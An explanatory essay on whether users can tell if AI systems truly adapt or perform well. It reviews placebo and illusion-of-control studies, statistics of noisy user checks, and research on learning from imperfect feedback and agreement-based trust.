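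Kloft and colleagues checked whether people had just skimmed the negative description. In an online study with 90 people, about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. This group was less optimistic about their performance with the AI but still rated it above neutral, at 4.59 on a scale where 4 is neutral, compared with 5.11 in the other group. Only their estimates of how many letters they would get right became about equal with and without the AI.

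Performance did differ slightly in the laboratory study. With the supposed AI on, people responded in an average of 604 milliseconds, compared with 611 with it off, and got 90.1% of answers right, compared with 89.4%. Kloft and colleagues alternated which condition came first, so they could separate this difference from the effect of practice, which made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half. A user who did the task once without the AI and then once with it would therefore mostly measure the effect of practice. It is also uncertain whether belief caused the small gain, because the gain did not vary with how much people later said they had believed in the AI. Only 27 of the 64 said they had believed in it fully.

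Using a device can correct some false expectations about it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse in three conditions. The experimenters told them in one condition that the mouse was normal, in another that an AI was predicting and smoothing their movements, and in the third that the AI was also using readings from a sensor under their other hand. They randomly assigned students to the six possible orders of the conditions.

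Before each condition, participants rated how well they expected to do compared with the other conditions. The averages were 3.6 out of 7 for the normal mouse and 5.6 for both the predictive AI and the sensor. Afterwards, their ratings of effort and usability did not differ clearly between conditions. Usability was lowest with the sensor (73 out of 100, compared with 83 for the other two), but this difference was not significant in the more suitable statistical test. Speed and accuracy were also nearly the same.

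Yet in interviews many participants described the predictive mouse as smoother or faster, and a few complained that it overshot the target. One wondered whether they were "just more practised", but nobody suspected deception, even when asked. A specific comment can therefore sound like good evidence of adaptation and still be wrong.

This study's results may differ from those of the puzzle experiments partly because the questions differed. Kosch and colleagues asked people how well they had done compared with another condition, which someone can answer from the description alone. Rating the effort a task took draws more directly on experience, and these ratings did not distinguish the conditions in any of the three papers. Von Felten and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people know very well how a mouse should feel. With only 28 participants, the study could also have missed a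 small effect.

False descriptions affect enjoyment too. *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2015) found that players felt more immersed in a game when told that it contained adaptive AI, although it did not. According to Vice, the game was *Don't Starve*, in which players gather food and tools to survive in a wilderness, and the 21 players were told that the AI could design the map around their level of skill. Players would have had difficulty checking this, because finding plenty of food could come from a generous map, good luck or more experience. The paper also includes a study with separate groups, which rules out practice on one version as an explanation for differences in how players experienced the other.

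In a later paper, *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2019) note that earlier work found benefits both from real difficulty adaptation and from merely claiming it. A player's enjoyment is therefore poor evidence that a game adapts, though enjoyment may be all the player cares about.

### Sliders that do nothing useful

Users can misjudge even a control setting, which should be easier to check than the adaptations above because they act first and then see what changes. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a Twitter feed when they had a slider for the popularity of posts, even if the slider shuffled the posts at random. Some participants saw posts that contradicted the setting and still found ways to explain how they fitted it.

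Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated much of this experiment with 762 US adults, who browsed a feed for 60 seconds. Some participants had no slider, some had a working one, and some had a placebo slider that divided the posts into seven random groups. Both sliders had the same label, which allowed a direct comparison. Each post showed its number of likes, so users could check whether the slider was sorting by popularity.

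Vaccaro and colleagues had found that the placebo slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. In Hsu and colleagues' study, the largest difference between any two groups was between a working slider and a randomly ordered feed without a slider. They estimated this difference at only 0.13 points, and very probably less than 0.45. Even the working slider did little for satisfaction, so users had hardly any benefit to detect.

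Only about 30% of the people with a slider used it, and those who did felt slightly more in control. Compared with not using a slider, using the working one multiplied the odds of a high rating by about 1.3 (94% interval 0.94 to 1.7), and using the placebo multiplied them by 1.5 (0.98 to 2.0). Users' ratings therefore did not distinguish the working slider from the placebo. Moving the placebo slider did change which posts appeared, though not in the promised way, so the feeling of control was not entirely mistaken. Hsu and colleagues did not ask people whether the slider sorted posts by popularity, so some may have noticed that it didn't and enjoyed the new posts anyway.

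Hsu and colleagues also tested why a placebo slider might please people. They added a button that only swapped the first two threads of posts, to see whether clicking was satisfying in itself, and a random feed with no setting, to see whether people liked the variety. Neither noticeably raised satisfaction. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied either. The results best fit the idea that people who expect a slider to improve the feed use it and then see the improvement they expected.

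In follow-up experiments, Hsu and colleagues recruited regular Twitter users and gave some of them all three versions in a balanced order. The effect was again small, and the order made little difference. The effect may have been larger in 2018 because the original feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider, even a random one, gave people more posts to read, while people without a slider saw only the first ten. If so, part of the original "placebo" effect was a real benefit.

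In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) cast doubt on a broader version of the idea. Earlier research had suggested that people feel more likely to get a good outcome when they choose between identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same chance of winning. In 17 experiments with more than 10,000 participants, choice rarely had this effect unless it improved people's chances. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that the options differed, and choosing let them act on that belief.

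This may also apply to the sliders. Hsu and colleagues could randomly assign people a slider but could not make them use it. People who moved it may already have believed that popular posts were better, or may have been more inclined to enjoy the task. The case for a strong illusion of control therefore looks weak. Ratings were similar for working and broken sliders, which supports neither a strong illusion nor the claim that users can spot a control that doesn't work.

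There is better evidence that false information about personal fit can change behaviour. Hsu and colleagues describe an experiment around 2014 in which the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of their true scores. People who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start and continue a conversation as people who saw a low one. Hsu and colleagues also mention an "emotion meter" for writing that people judged accurate even though its readings were random.

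### Assistants that respond to feedback

In two studies from 2026, users did seem to notice real differences. In both, everyone got the same description but the system's behavior varied, which is necessary to test whether users can detect a difference.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that offers suggestions without being asked. Thirty-four people first compared pairs of responses to short illustrated scenes, such as a morning routine. Each pair contained one response from a personalised assistant and one from a generic assistant, in random order. Participants chose the personalised response 62% of the time.

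The assistant had adapted to invented characters rather than to the participants who judged it, and the participants did not know those characters' preferences. The result suggests that the personalised responses were somewhat better for people in general, perhaps because they were more considerate about timing or asked before acting. It does not show that participants recognised a response suited to themselves.

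The same people then had ten interactions with one of three assistants. The static assistant never changed, the adaptive one adjusted after each round of feedback, and the mixed one alternated between these two behaviors. Participants rated each suggestion on qualities such as timing and intrusiveness, and could add a comment. Xuan and colleagues described the assistants as different "personalities" so that nobody would expect one of them to adapt.

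Participants rated the adaptive assistant higher on average than the static one for perceived adaptation, trust, comfort and satisfaction, with the mixed assistant generally in between. Several people with the static assistant noticed that their ratings did not seem to affect what it did later. Some with the mixed assistant could identify which interactions had reflected their earlier feedback. Participants had good evidence of adaptation because they could compare their requests with what the assistant did next, such as whether its messages got shorter after they asked for shorter ones.

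The ratings are only suggestive, because each assistant had about 11 users, and Xuan and colleagues treat the results as descriptive. Each person used only one assistant, so the order of assistants could not have affected the ratings, and practice within the ten interactions was similar in each group. Users trusted the adaptive assistant more, as we would expect if their trust was calibrated. But the study did not measure performance, so we can't tell whether the adaptive assistant helped people get more done or whether they trusted it the right amount.

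### Help at the right and wrong moments

In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) measured the performance of 32 people answering general-knowledge questions. A computer tracked their mouse movements and their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal, and offered help when these signals suggested that someone was struggling. Anyone who accepted could select part of the question and get an explanation from a language model.

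The adaptation rule changed how readily the computer offered help. In the aligned version, the computer offered help more readily after the person answered wrongly without help or accepted an offer, and less readily after they declined an offer or answered correctly without help. The reversed version (which Liu and colleagues call "misaligned") did the opposite in each case, and the random version made arbitrary adjustments. Participants knew that an AI might offer help, but not what triggered the offers or that there were different versions. Each person answered 20 questions with each version, in random order.

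| | Aligned | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Offers of help (average) | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Offers accepted (average) | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Benevolence rating (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.41 | 3.08 |

Both performance and ratings differed between the aligned version and the other two. Participants also found the aligned version more efficient and dependable, and thought they had performed better with less effort. In interviews, 16 of the 32 described differences in when or how often help had appeared. People could evidently distinguish these versions even though the aligned one correctly judged whether someone needed help only 61% of the time, according to participants' answers after each question.

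Liu and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 41% to 62%, but the lower figure comes from a calibration round that everyone completed first. The increase therefore combines the effects of practice, having help at all, and having well-timed help. The differences between the three versions are a fairer measure of the effect of timing because their order was random. In the statistical model, accuracy was 7 percentage points higher with the aligned version than with the random one (95% confidence interval 2 to 12) and 10 points higher than with the reversed one (5 to 16).

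These differences may not be entirely due to timing, since the aligned version also made more offers on average. That difference was not statistically significant, but it could still matter. Dividing the average number of accepted offers by the average number made gives acceptance rates of about 69% for the aligned version, 61% for the random one and 52% for the reversed one. If people had accepted the random version's offers at the aligned version's rate, they would have accepted 7.8 instead of 6.8, still two fewer than with the aligned version. The number of offers therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the original gap between those two versions, and about half of the gap between the aligned and reversed versions.

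The extra help could account for the whole difference in accuracy. People accepted 3.7 more offers with the aligned version than with the reversed version, and answered about two more questions correctly. Help would explain this if slightly more than half of the additional explanations turned a wrong answer into a right one. A stricter experiment would give each person the same number of offers in every round and vary only which questions they appeared on. Users can notice when a system gives them more of the help they want, but we don't yet know how well they can judge the timing of that help alone.

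### What makes an adaptation detectable

Users can detect an adaptation if it has a visible effect that a sham would seldom produce. Shortening messages on request meets this condition, because a static assistant is unlikely to start writing shorter messages just after a user asks for them. The rule for word puzzles was just as easy to understand, but random puzzles produced much of the same pattern, so participants needed to know both the rule and what would have happened without it.

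An adaptation to stress is harder to check because people can't see the reading that supposedly triggers it. They may misjudge their own stress, and a vague description of the adaptation lets them count almost any change as a response. A system could make checking easier by showing what it has detected and what it will do next. If it displayed "high stress, so the next puzzle will be shorter", the user could check whether the next puzzle was shorter, though not whether the stress reading was accurate.

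Experiencing different versions also helps users detect adaptation. Someone who has used only one version must compare it with an imagined alternative, and the description may shape what they imagine. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study used all three versions within an hour, and some remembered getting help in one round but not the next. A change spread over many small choices may be noticeable only in total. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), 90 people rated messages encouraging physical activity, some of which a language model had tailored to their personality. Tailoring made no detectable difference to ratings of individual messages, but people's overall impressions varied with how much tailored material they had seen. Overall ratings may therefore pick up something that single ratings miss, though this does not show that people recognised the tailoring.

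A user who correctly notices an adaptation may still be unable to tell whether it helps. With 20 questions in each round and about 60% of answers right, luck alone would typically shift the difference between a person's scores in two rounds by around 15 percentage points. The true average differences in Liu and colleagues' experiment were about 7 and 10 points, so few participants could have identified the best version from their own scores, even if they had seen them. Participants could notice that help came when they wanted it, but the researchers needed the results of all 32 people to show that the version participants preferred also produced more right answers.

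## How much can a noisy check reveal?

Users who test a system themselves can be misled by luck in a short record and by errors in the judgement they rely on. If those errors are random, we can calculate how much they obscure the system's performance.

### What a pass rate means

The chat assistant described earlier chooses between a brief and a long answer to each question. One length is better, and the assistant picks it with probability p. The user then judges which length would have been better, and is right with probability q. A choice passes the check if the user agrees with it and fails otherwise. We assume for now that the user's mistakes are independent of the assistant's.

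A choice can pass in two ways. Either the user and the assistant are both right, or they are both wrong, because with only two lengths two wrong verdicts must coincide:

pass rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the assistant is right 90% of the time and the user 75%, we would expect these results from 1,000 choices:

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 675 | 225 | 900 |
| Assistant wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
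| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Only 70% of the choices pass, so a user who takes the checks at face value underrates the assistant by 20 points. More checks would only make the user surer of the wrong figure. An error about a right choice can only turn a pass into a fail, and most of the assistant's choices are right, so most of the user's errors lower the pass rate. Random errors in ratings average out because they can go in either direction. A user would overrate a poor assistant, since one that is right 30% of the time would pass 40% of its checks.

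A user who knows q can undo the distortion by solving the equation for p:

p = (pass rate − (1 − q)) ÷ (2q − 1) = (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.50 = 0.90

This is a special case of a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the general form, which allows two different error rates. Sensitivity is here the share of right choices that pass, and specificity is the share of wrong choices that fail:

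p = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The 20-point gap depends on the two rates being equal. A lenient user who passes 95% of right choices and fails 55% of wrong ones would pass exactly 90% of this assistant's choices, and so estimate its accuracy correctly by luck. A strict user who passes 55% of right choices and fails 95% of wrong ones would pass only 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem when one language model grades another's answers. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones will overrate any system that is less than 75% accurate and underrate any that is more accurate.

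### How well the user must know their own accuracy

The correction is sensitive to q. A 70% pass rate implies that the assistant is 83% accurate if the user is right 80% of the time, but 100% accurate if the user is right 70% of the time. With q at 0.75, the long-run pass rate must be between 25% and 75%, so a user who found that 80% of choices passed would calculate an accuracy of 110%. Over many checks, such a result means that q is wrong or that the errors are not independent.

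The usual way to estimate q is to check cases where the truth is known, but a few cases are not enough. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Using another study's estimates of the test's error rates, they corrected the figure to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which other researchers had estimated from only 32 people without HIV. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines how often language models recommend items missing from a catalogue. It had even fewer known cases, only three missing films, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

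Anyone who has a set of known outcomes could also use them to measure the assistant's accuracy directly, which is often better. Lee and colleagues work out when it is more precise to use the known cases to estimate the check's error rates and then correct the results of a very large number of noisy checks. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, their formula implies that the check must be right about 93% of the time for this to be more precise. At q = 0.75, measuring accuracy directly is more precise, however many noisy checks the user adds.

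*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a way to combine the two. The method starts with the accuracy in the known cases and adjusts it if those cases passed more or fewer checks than the rest. In our example, 50 known outcomes plus an unlimited number of noisy checks would be about as informative as 56 known outcomes alone.

The correction is more useful when the assistant changes. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the system's accuracy changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A user who has carefully measured their own q on one version of the assistant could therefore reuse it on the next, without finding new cases with known outcomes. This would fail if the new version's mistakes were harder to spot.

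A user without any known outcomes can still learn something about q by judging the same choices twice, some weeks apart. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the verdicts will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

At q = 0.75 the agreement is 62.5%. A user who finds this level of agreement can infer that q is 0.75 only by assuming that they do better than chance, because q = 0.25 gives the same agreement. But people may remember their first verdict, and a preference for long answers would affect both verdicts in the same way. Either would raise the agreement and make the user's judgement look better than it is.

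### How many checks it takes

A noisy check also makes good and bad systems look more alike. Subtracting one system's pass rate from another's gives

difference in pass rates = (2q − 1) × difference in accuracy

At q = 0.75, a 20-point difference in accuracy becomes a 10-point difference in pass rates. At q = 0.6 it becomes 4 points, and at q = 0.5, where the user is guessing, it disappears. This may explain why participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment did not favour the accurate adviser when they had no feedback. The students who had tried the questions earlier scored 47%. At q = 0.47, an adviser that is always right would pass 47% of its checks and one that is always wrong would pass 53%.

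The table illustrates how much time this takes when the assistant is right 90% of the time and the user wants to rule out an accuracy of only 70%. It uses the common standards of a 5% two-sided test and 80% power. The user would therefore wrongly reject 70% in 5% of such trials if it were the true figure, and correctly reject it in 80% of them if the true figure were 90%.

| User's judgement is right | Pass rate if assistant is 70% accurate | Pass rate if assistant is 90% accurate | Checks needed |
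|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 70% | 90% | 34 |
| 75% of the time | 60% | 70% | 182 |
| 60% of the time | 54% | 58% | 1,212 |

At ten checks a day, the user would need four days with perfect judgement, just under three weeks at q = 0.75 and four months at q = 0.6. The figures come from a standard formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If a is the pass rate expected at 70% accuracy and b the pass rate expected at 90%,

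checks needed = [(1.96 × √(a(1 − a)) + 0.842 × √(b(1 − b))) ÷ (b − a)]²

The formula replaces the exact distribution of passes with a smooth curve. NIST also gives a correction for this, which raises the three figures slightly, to 39, 192 and 1,237.

Other assumptions matter more. The user must know q exactly to know what pass rate to expect from an assistant that is 70% accurate. They must also pick cases at random, rather than use tests that a tool has selected to expose errors. The 70% is a fixed benchmark, so the user tests only one assistant. Comparing two assistants of unknown accuracy would take about 356 checks of each at q = 0.75, or 712 in all.

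Finally, each check must be a fresh piece of evidence. A user who is tired one evening may misjudge several answers in a row, and ten checks from that evening will then reveal less than ten checks from separate days. If the user makes ten checks per evening and the results within an evening have a correlation of just 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The 182 checks become about 346. Spreading the checks over more days would bring the number down again.

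### When to override a choice that fails

Even a user who knows the assistant's overall accuracy has to decide what to do when a particular choice fails the check. In the table of 1,000 choices, 300 failed, but the assistant was right about 225 of them:

chance that a failed choice is right = p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = 0.225 ÷ 0.300 = 0.75

The failed check lowers the chance that the choice is right from 90% to 75%, but the assistant is still three times as likely to be right as the user. Overriding all 300 failed choices would fix 75 and spoil 225, leaving 750 right instead of 900. This matches the user's own accuracy of 75%, because someone who overrides every choice they disagree with always ends up with the verdict they would have reached without the assistant.

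Overriding pays only when a failed choice is more likely to be wrong than right, which requires (1 − p)q > p(1 − q). The term pq cancels, leaving

q > p

The user should therefore override only if their own judgement is more accurate than the assistant's. If the assistant were right 70% of the time, a choice that failed the check would have a 44% chance of being right, and the same user should override it. To apply this rule, the user already needs calibrated trust. The rule also means that a user can sensibly accept a choice they would consider wrong on their own judgement alone.

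The rule can change if the user's accuracy varies and they know when it is high. For example, a user might be right 95% of the time about recipes, which make up a fifth of their questions, and 70% of the time about everything else, for the same 75% average. If the assistant is right 90% of the time on both, overriding failed choices only on recipes raises the final accuracy from 90% to 91%. The photographers who override automatic exposure in snowy scenes use this kind of knowledge, though the camera is also less accurate than usual in snow.

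The best response to a failed check also depends on how much time the user would lose from each kind of mistake. Suppose a brief answer fails the check, and there is a 25% chance that the user needed a long one. The user would lose ten minutes if a detail were missing, and one minute reading a long answer unnecessarily. On average, the user would lose 2.5 minutes by keeping the brief answer and 0.75 minutes by asking for the long one. The user should therefore ask for the long answer, even though the assistant was probably right to give the brief one.

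The rule also holds with more than two options, provided that the user has a particular alternative in mind. If that alternative and the algorithm's choice are both wrong, switching makes no difference. A user who senses only that something is wrong gains less, because they still have to find the right option.

A second check would help if its errors were independent of the first's. If the assistant's choice failed two independent checks, it would have a 50% chance of being right, and if it failed three, a 25% chance. But a user who rereads the same answer a minute later will probably repeat any mistake from the first check, so the second adds little.

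### Ratings that recover by themselves

Many adaptation rules act when something has gone badly, and users then look for an improvement. In these cases, even an honest and careful comparison of ratings before and after the adaptation can mislead.

Take a version of the assistant that changes its tone whenever the user gives an answer a low rating. The user's ratings average 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and the change of tone has no effect at all. Successive ratings have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because the user tends to ask about the same subject for a while. A rating of 3, which is 2 standard deviations below average, triggers the rule. The best prediction for the next rating is

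5 + 0.3 × (3 − 5) = 4.4

On average, the useless rule is followed by a gain of 1.4 points, or 1.4 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the next rating will be higher than 3 about 93% of the time, so the rule will seem to work almost every time the user checks. A harmful rule that lowered the next rating by half a point would still be followed by an average gain of 0.9 points.

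A very low rating usually reflects some bad luck as well as a poor answer. The bad luck does not carry over to the next answer, so the next rating tends to be higher. This effect is called regression to the mean, and Francis Galton discovered it in the nineteenth century in the heights of parents and children. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives an example in which the correlation between the two heights is 0.5, so parents one standard deviation taller than average have children who are only half a standard deviation taller than average.

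The expected gain is (1 − correlation) × the distance below average. If a low rating had no correlation with the next one, the expected gain would be the full 2 points. If the cause persisted and the correlation were 0.8, the gain would be only 0.4. The calculation also assumes that the user's average stays the same and that the trigger is a rating of exactly 3. A rule that acted on every rating of 3 or below would be followed by a larger gain, about 1.7 if ratings follow a bell curve, because some of those ratings would be below 3.

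The effect reverses for a rule that prompts a change after success. If the assistant tried something new after each rating of 7, the next rating would be 1.4 points lower on average, and the user might blame a harmless change.

Researchers evaluating medical programmes face the same problem, because patients often join when they are at their worst. *Regression toward the mean* gives the example of rehabilitation, where people tend to credit the treatment with all of a patient's recovery. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends looking at periods without a programme or at a control group. The assistant's user could likewise look at what happened after equally low ratings when the rule was off. If ratings recovered by 1.4 points then too, the recovery can't be credited to the change of tone.

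### Systems that learn from noisy checks

Some systems use a noisy check to improve themselves, so we can measure the effect of its errors by comparing it with a perfect check. Förster, Biasiucci and colleagues (2010), in *On the use of brain decoded signals*, made this comparison with a program that recognises hand gestures. The noisy check used error-related potentials, which are brief changes in the brain's electrical activity when someone notices a mistake. Electrodes on the scalp can detect them, so the user does not have to press a button or even decide to give feedback.

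Learning from the user raised the program's accuracy by 13.9% when the error signals were perfect and by 4.9% when they were as unreliable as the real ones, according to the published abstract. The abstract in the university's online repository gives 9.58% and 3.29%. In both versions, the unreliable signals produced about a third of the gain from perfect ones.

Chavarriaga, Biasiucci and colleagues describe the experiment in more detail in *Adaptation of Hybrid Human-Computer Interaction Systems using EEG Error-Related Potentials*. Seven men played a memory game by moving and closing one hand, making about 2,700 gestures each. Sensors read the gestures accurately, but the researchers made the game carry out the wrong command between 5% and 33% of the time to provoke the brain response. They later used the recordings to simulate learning, training a recogniser on other people's gestures and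 then letting it adapt to a new person. Whenever the brain signal indicated no error, the recogniser treated its guess as correct and added the gesture to its examples. In this analysis the gain was at most 6.4% with real signals, compared with 16.8% with perfect ones.

In the two-option model, a poor signal can still help. If a recogniser is right 80% of the time and the signal 75%, then out of 1,000 guesses, 600 right ones and 50 wrong ones pass the check. This cuts the share of new examples with the wrong label from 20% to about 8%, but the recogniser also throws away 200 good examples.

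The simulation satisfies the model's assumptions better than daily use would. The game's errors were random, so they did not depend on how clearly the person had gestured. A real recogniser would fail mostly on unclear gestures, and the user might blame their own gesture instead of the program. The brain signal may also weaken during a long session, which would lower q. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 articles, all reporting laboratory work, and describes experiments in which boredom and a heavy mental workload made the signal smaller.

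Achanccaray and colleagues report that the average accuracy of error detection ranged from 54% to 87.2%. These figures are hard to interpret as values of q because in most experiments the robot erred in only 20% to 35% of trials. A detector that never reported an error would be right 65% to 80% of the time without revealing anything about whether the robot had erred. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative because for this detector they add up to 1, which would make the correction formula divide by zero.

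The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system uses it. In the gesture simulation, a false alarm only wasted a good example. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* describes a robot that also learns from negative feedback, so a false alarm teaches it that a correct action was wrong.

A designer can limit the damage from a noisy signal by giving it less weight. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles, using brain recordings from 12 people as an additional reward. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the brain signal, 37% with a moderate weight on it and 14% with the highest weight. Results varied widely between runs, and the moderate weight was the best of five tested, so some of its advantage is probably luck. But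 in further tests with that weight, the arm learned faster with nearly every person's signals.

Researchers can vary a check's error rate directly when they train a model to write code. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Rate or Fate?* that the effect of noise depends on sensitivity + specificity − 1, which equals 2q − 1 when the two rates are the same. Noise slows learning without changing the final result when this value is positive, but the model learns to prefer wrong answers when it is negative. The researchers found the same turning point when they trained a small language model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted test results.

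Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the loss in a similar experiment. They grouped attempts by problem and reversed all the test results in some groups, chosen at random. When they reversed up to 20% of the groups, the trained model scored within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean results. It scored about 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are rough, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

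The pattern of errors mattered as well as their number. With 10% of results reversed, the model's best score was 0.891 when the errors affected whole groups and 0.854 when they affected individual tests at random, though the second figure comes from only two training runs. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a wrong result could be followed by a correct one, which would not happen with a check that made the same mistake every time.

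## What if the user's own judgement is biased?

The calculations so far assumed that the user's errors were random and unrelated to the system's. Real users may make the same errors as the system, overrate their own skill or approve wrong results, and the system can change how they judge it. In all these cases, more checks can make users more confident in a false conclusion.

### Agreement without accuracy

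People who never learn the right answers can still notice how often a system agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people treat this agreement as a sign of accuracy. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. Participants read a profile of each pair, made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Lu and Yin knew what had happened at these real events but gave participants no feedback.

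In each of the first 20 cases, most people in a pilot study had confidently made the same prediction. That prediction was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6. Lu and Yin made up the predictions of three models. Each model was also right in 14 cases, but not the same 14.

| Model | Both right | Only majority right | Only model right | Both wrong | Model agrees with majority | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
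| High agreement | 14 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Medium agreement | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Low agreement | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

The high-agreement model made the same six errors as the majority. The low-agreement model got those six cases right but made errors on six others. Someone who predicted like the majority had nothing to gain from the high-agreement model, because its predictions always matched theirs. They could have used the low-agreement model to correct all six errors if they had known when to follow it.

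Everyone then made the same ten predictions, on cases that people found difficult, with the same advice. Participants who had started with the high-agreement model relied on it more than those who had started with the low-agreement model, switching to its answer more often when they disagreed with it, by about half a standard deviation. The pattern was similar whether the advice was right or wrong. Reliance, trust and participants' estimates of the model's accuracy all rose with agreement, although the three models were equally accurate.

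With two possible answers, a user and a system agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 58% of cases. Agreement rises to 100% if they make exactly the same errors and falls to 40% if they never err together. Lu and Yin's three models cover this range. A user who applied the earlier correction for independent errors would put the models' accuracy at 175%, 100% and 25%. The user could tell that something was wrong only from the 175%, which is impossible.

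A system that learns from its user is especially likely to share the user's errors. If someone keeps marking receipts as junk by mistake, their mail filter will learn to hide receipts, and its choices will match the user's more and more often. This growing agreement shows that the filter has learned to imitate the user, which is an improvement only if the user's marks are right.

### Giving more weight to confident judgements

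People may do better if they pay most attention to agreement on cases where they feel sure. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied this with virtual advisers presented as people rather than AI systems. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, heard an adviser's opinion and answered again. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that participants' first answers were right about 70% of the time.

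In the first experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Advisers who were right 80% of the time influenced participants more than those who were right 60% of the time, even when participants received no feedback on individual answers. Agreement is a useful sign of accuracy here, because a more accurate adviser will agree more often with anyone who does better than chance.

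The second experiment, with 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. Two advisers were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. In each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant's first answer about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. The less accurate adviser who agreed more often was designed to contradict only one in six of the participant's mistakes, while the more accurate adviser who agreed less often contradicted five in six.

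Without feedback, participants gave higher competence ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often. The advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, though it had a small effect on how far they changed participants' answers. Pescetelli and Yeung think participants weighed each agreement or disagreement by how sure they were of their own answer. An adviser who contradicts people mainly when they are wrong, and therefore less sure, loses less of their trust than one who contradicts them when they are right.

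The third experiment tested this more directly with three advisers with the same accuracy and overall rate of agreement. One agreed more often when participants felt sure. Without feedback, participants rated this adviser as more competent than a neutral one and let it influence them more.

Confidence helps only if people tend to be right when they feel sure. In the speed-dating experiment, people had felt sure about all 20 of the first cases, including the six that most of them got wrong. Anyone who judged a model by those cases would have given it credit for matching the wrong answers they were most confident in.

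Lu and Yin also varied participants' confidence in an experiment with 402 people. When participants disagreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it less, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases on which they agreed. This evidence is weaker than that from their first experiment because Lu and Yin excluded the 94 people who had agreed with the model most often, to make agreement equal across the groups. They did this after random assignment, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

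### How far feedback helps

The obvious remedy is to show people whether the advice was right. In the second dot experiment, half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The advisers' accuracy then accounted for about 20% of the variation in these participants' ratings, and agreement for about 6%. But they still rated advisers who agreed with them more highly than equally accurate advisers who agreed less often.

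In the third dot experiment, feedback partly reversed participants' preferences. They now rated the adviser who agreed mainly when they were unsure above the one who agreed mainly when they were sure. All the advisers were equally accurate, but the one who supported correct answers that participants doubted gave them more useful information.

Telling users a model's overall accuracy can also help. In another experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. Participants then relied on the 80% model more than on the 50% model, and how often they had agreed with the model had no clear overall effect on their reliance. However, people who had often agreed with the 80% model considered it more competent and reliable than did those who had often disagreed with it.

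Their reliance did not show the same preference. If anything, participants relied more on the 80% model when it had often disagreed with them, though the difference was not statistically significant. Lu and Yin suggest that these participants began to doubt themselves, which would have been reasonable. Suppose someone disagrees with the model in half of the cases and then learns that it was right in 80% of them. With two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The model was wrong in only 20% of cases, so the person can have been right against it in at most that many. Even if they were right every time they agreed, their own accuracy cannot exceed

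50% + 20% = 70%

People can thus learn something about both the model and themselves from an overall figure, but that figure may not apply to a particular user's cases. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, points out that a model can perform differently on data unlike the data used to measure its accuracy. A mail filter that was 95% accurate on a developer's test messages might do much worse for someone whose work email looks like advertising.

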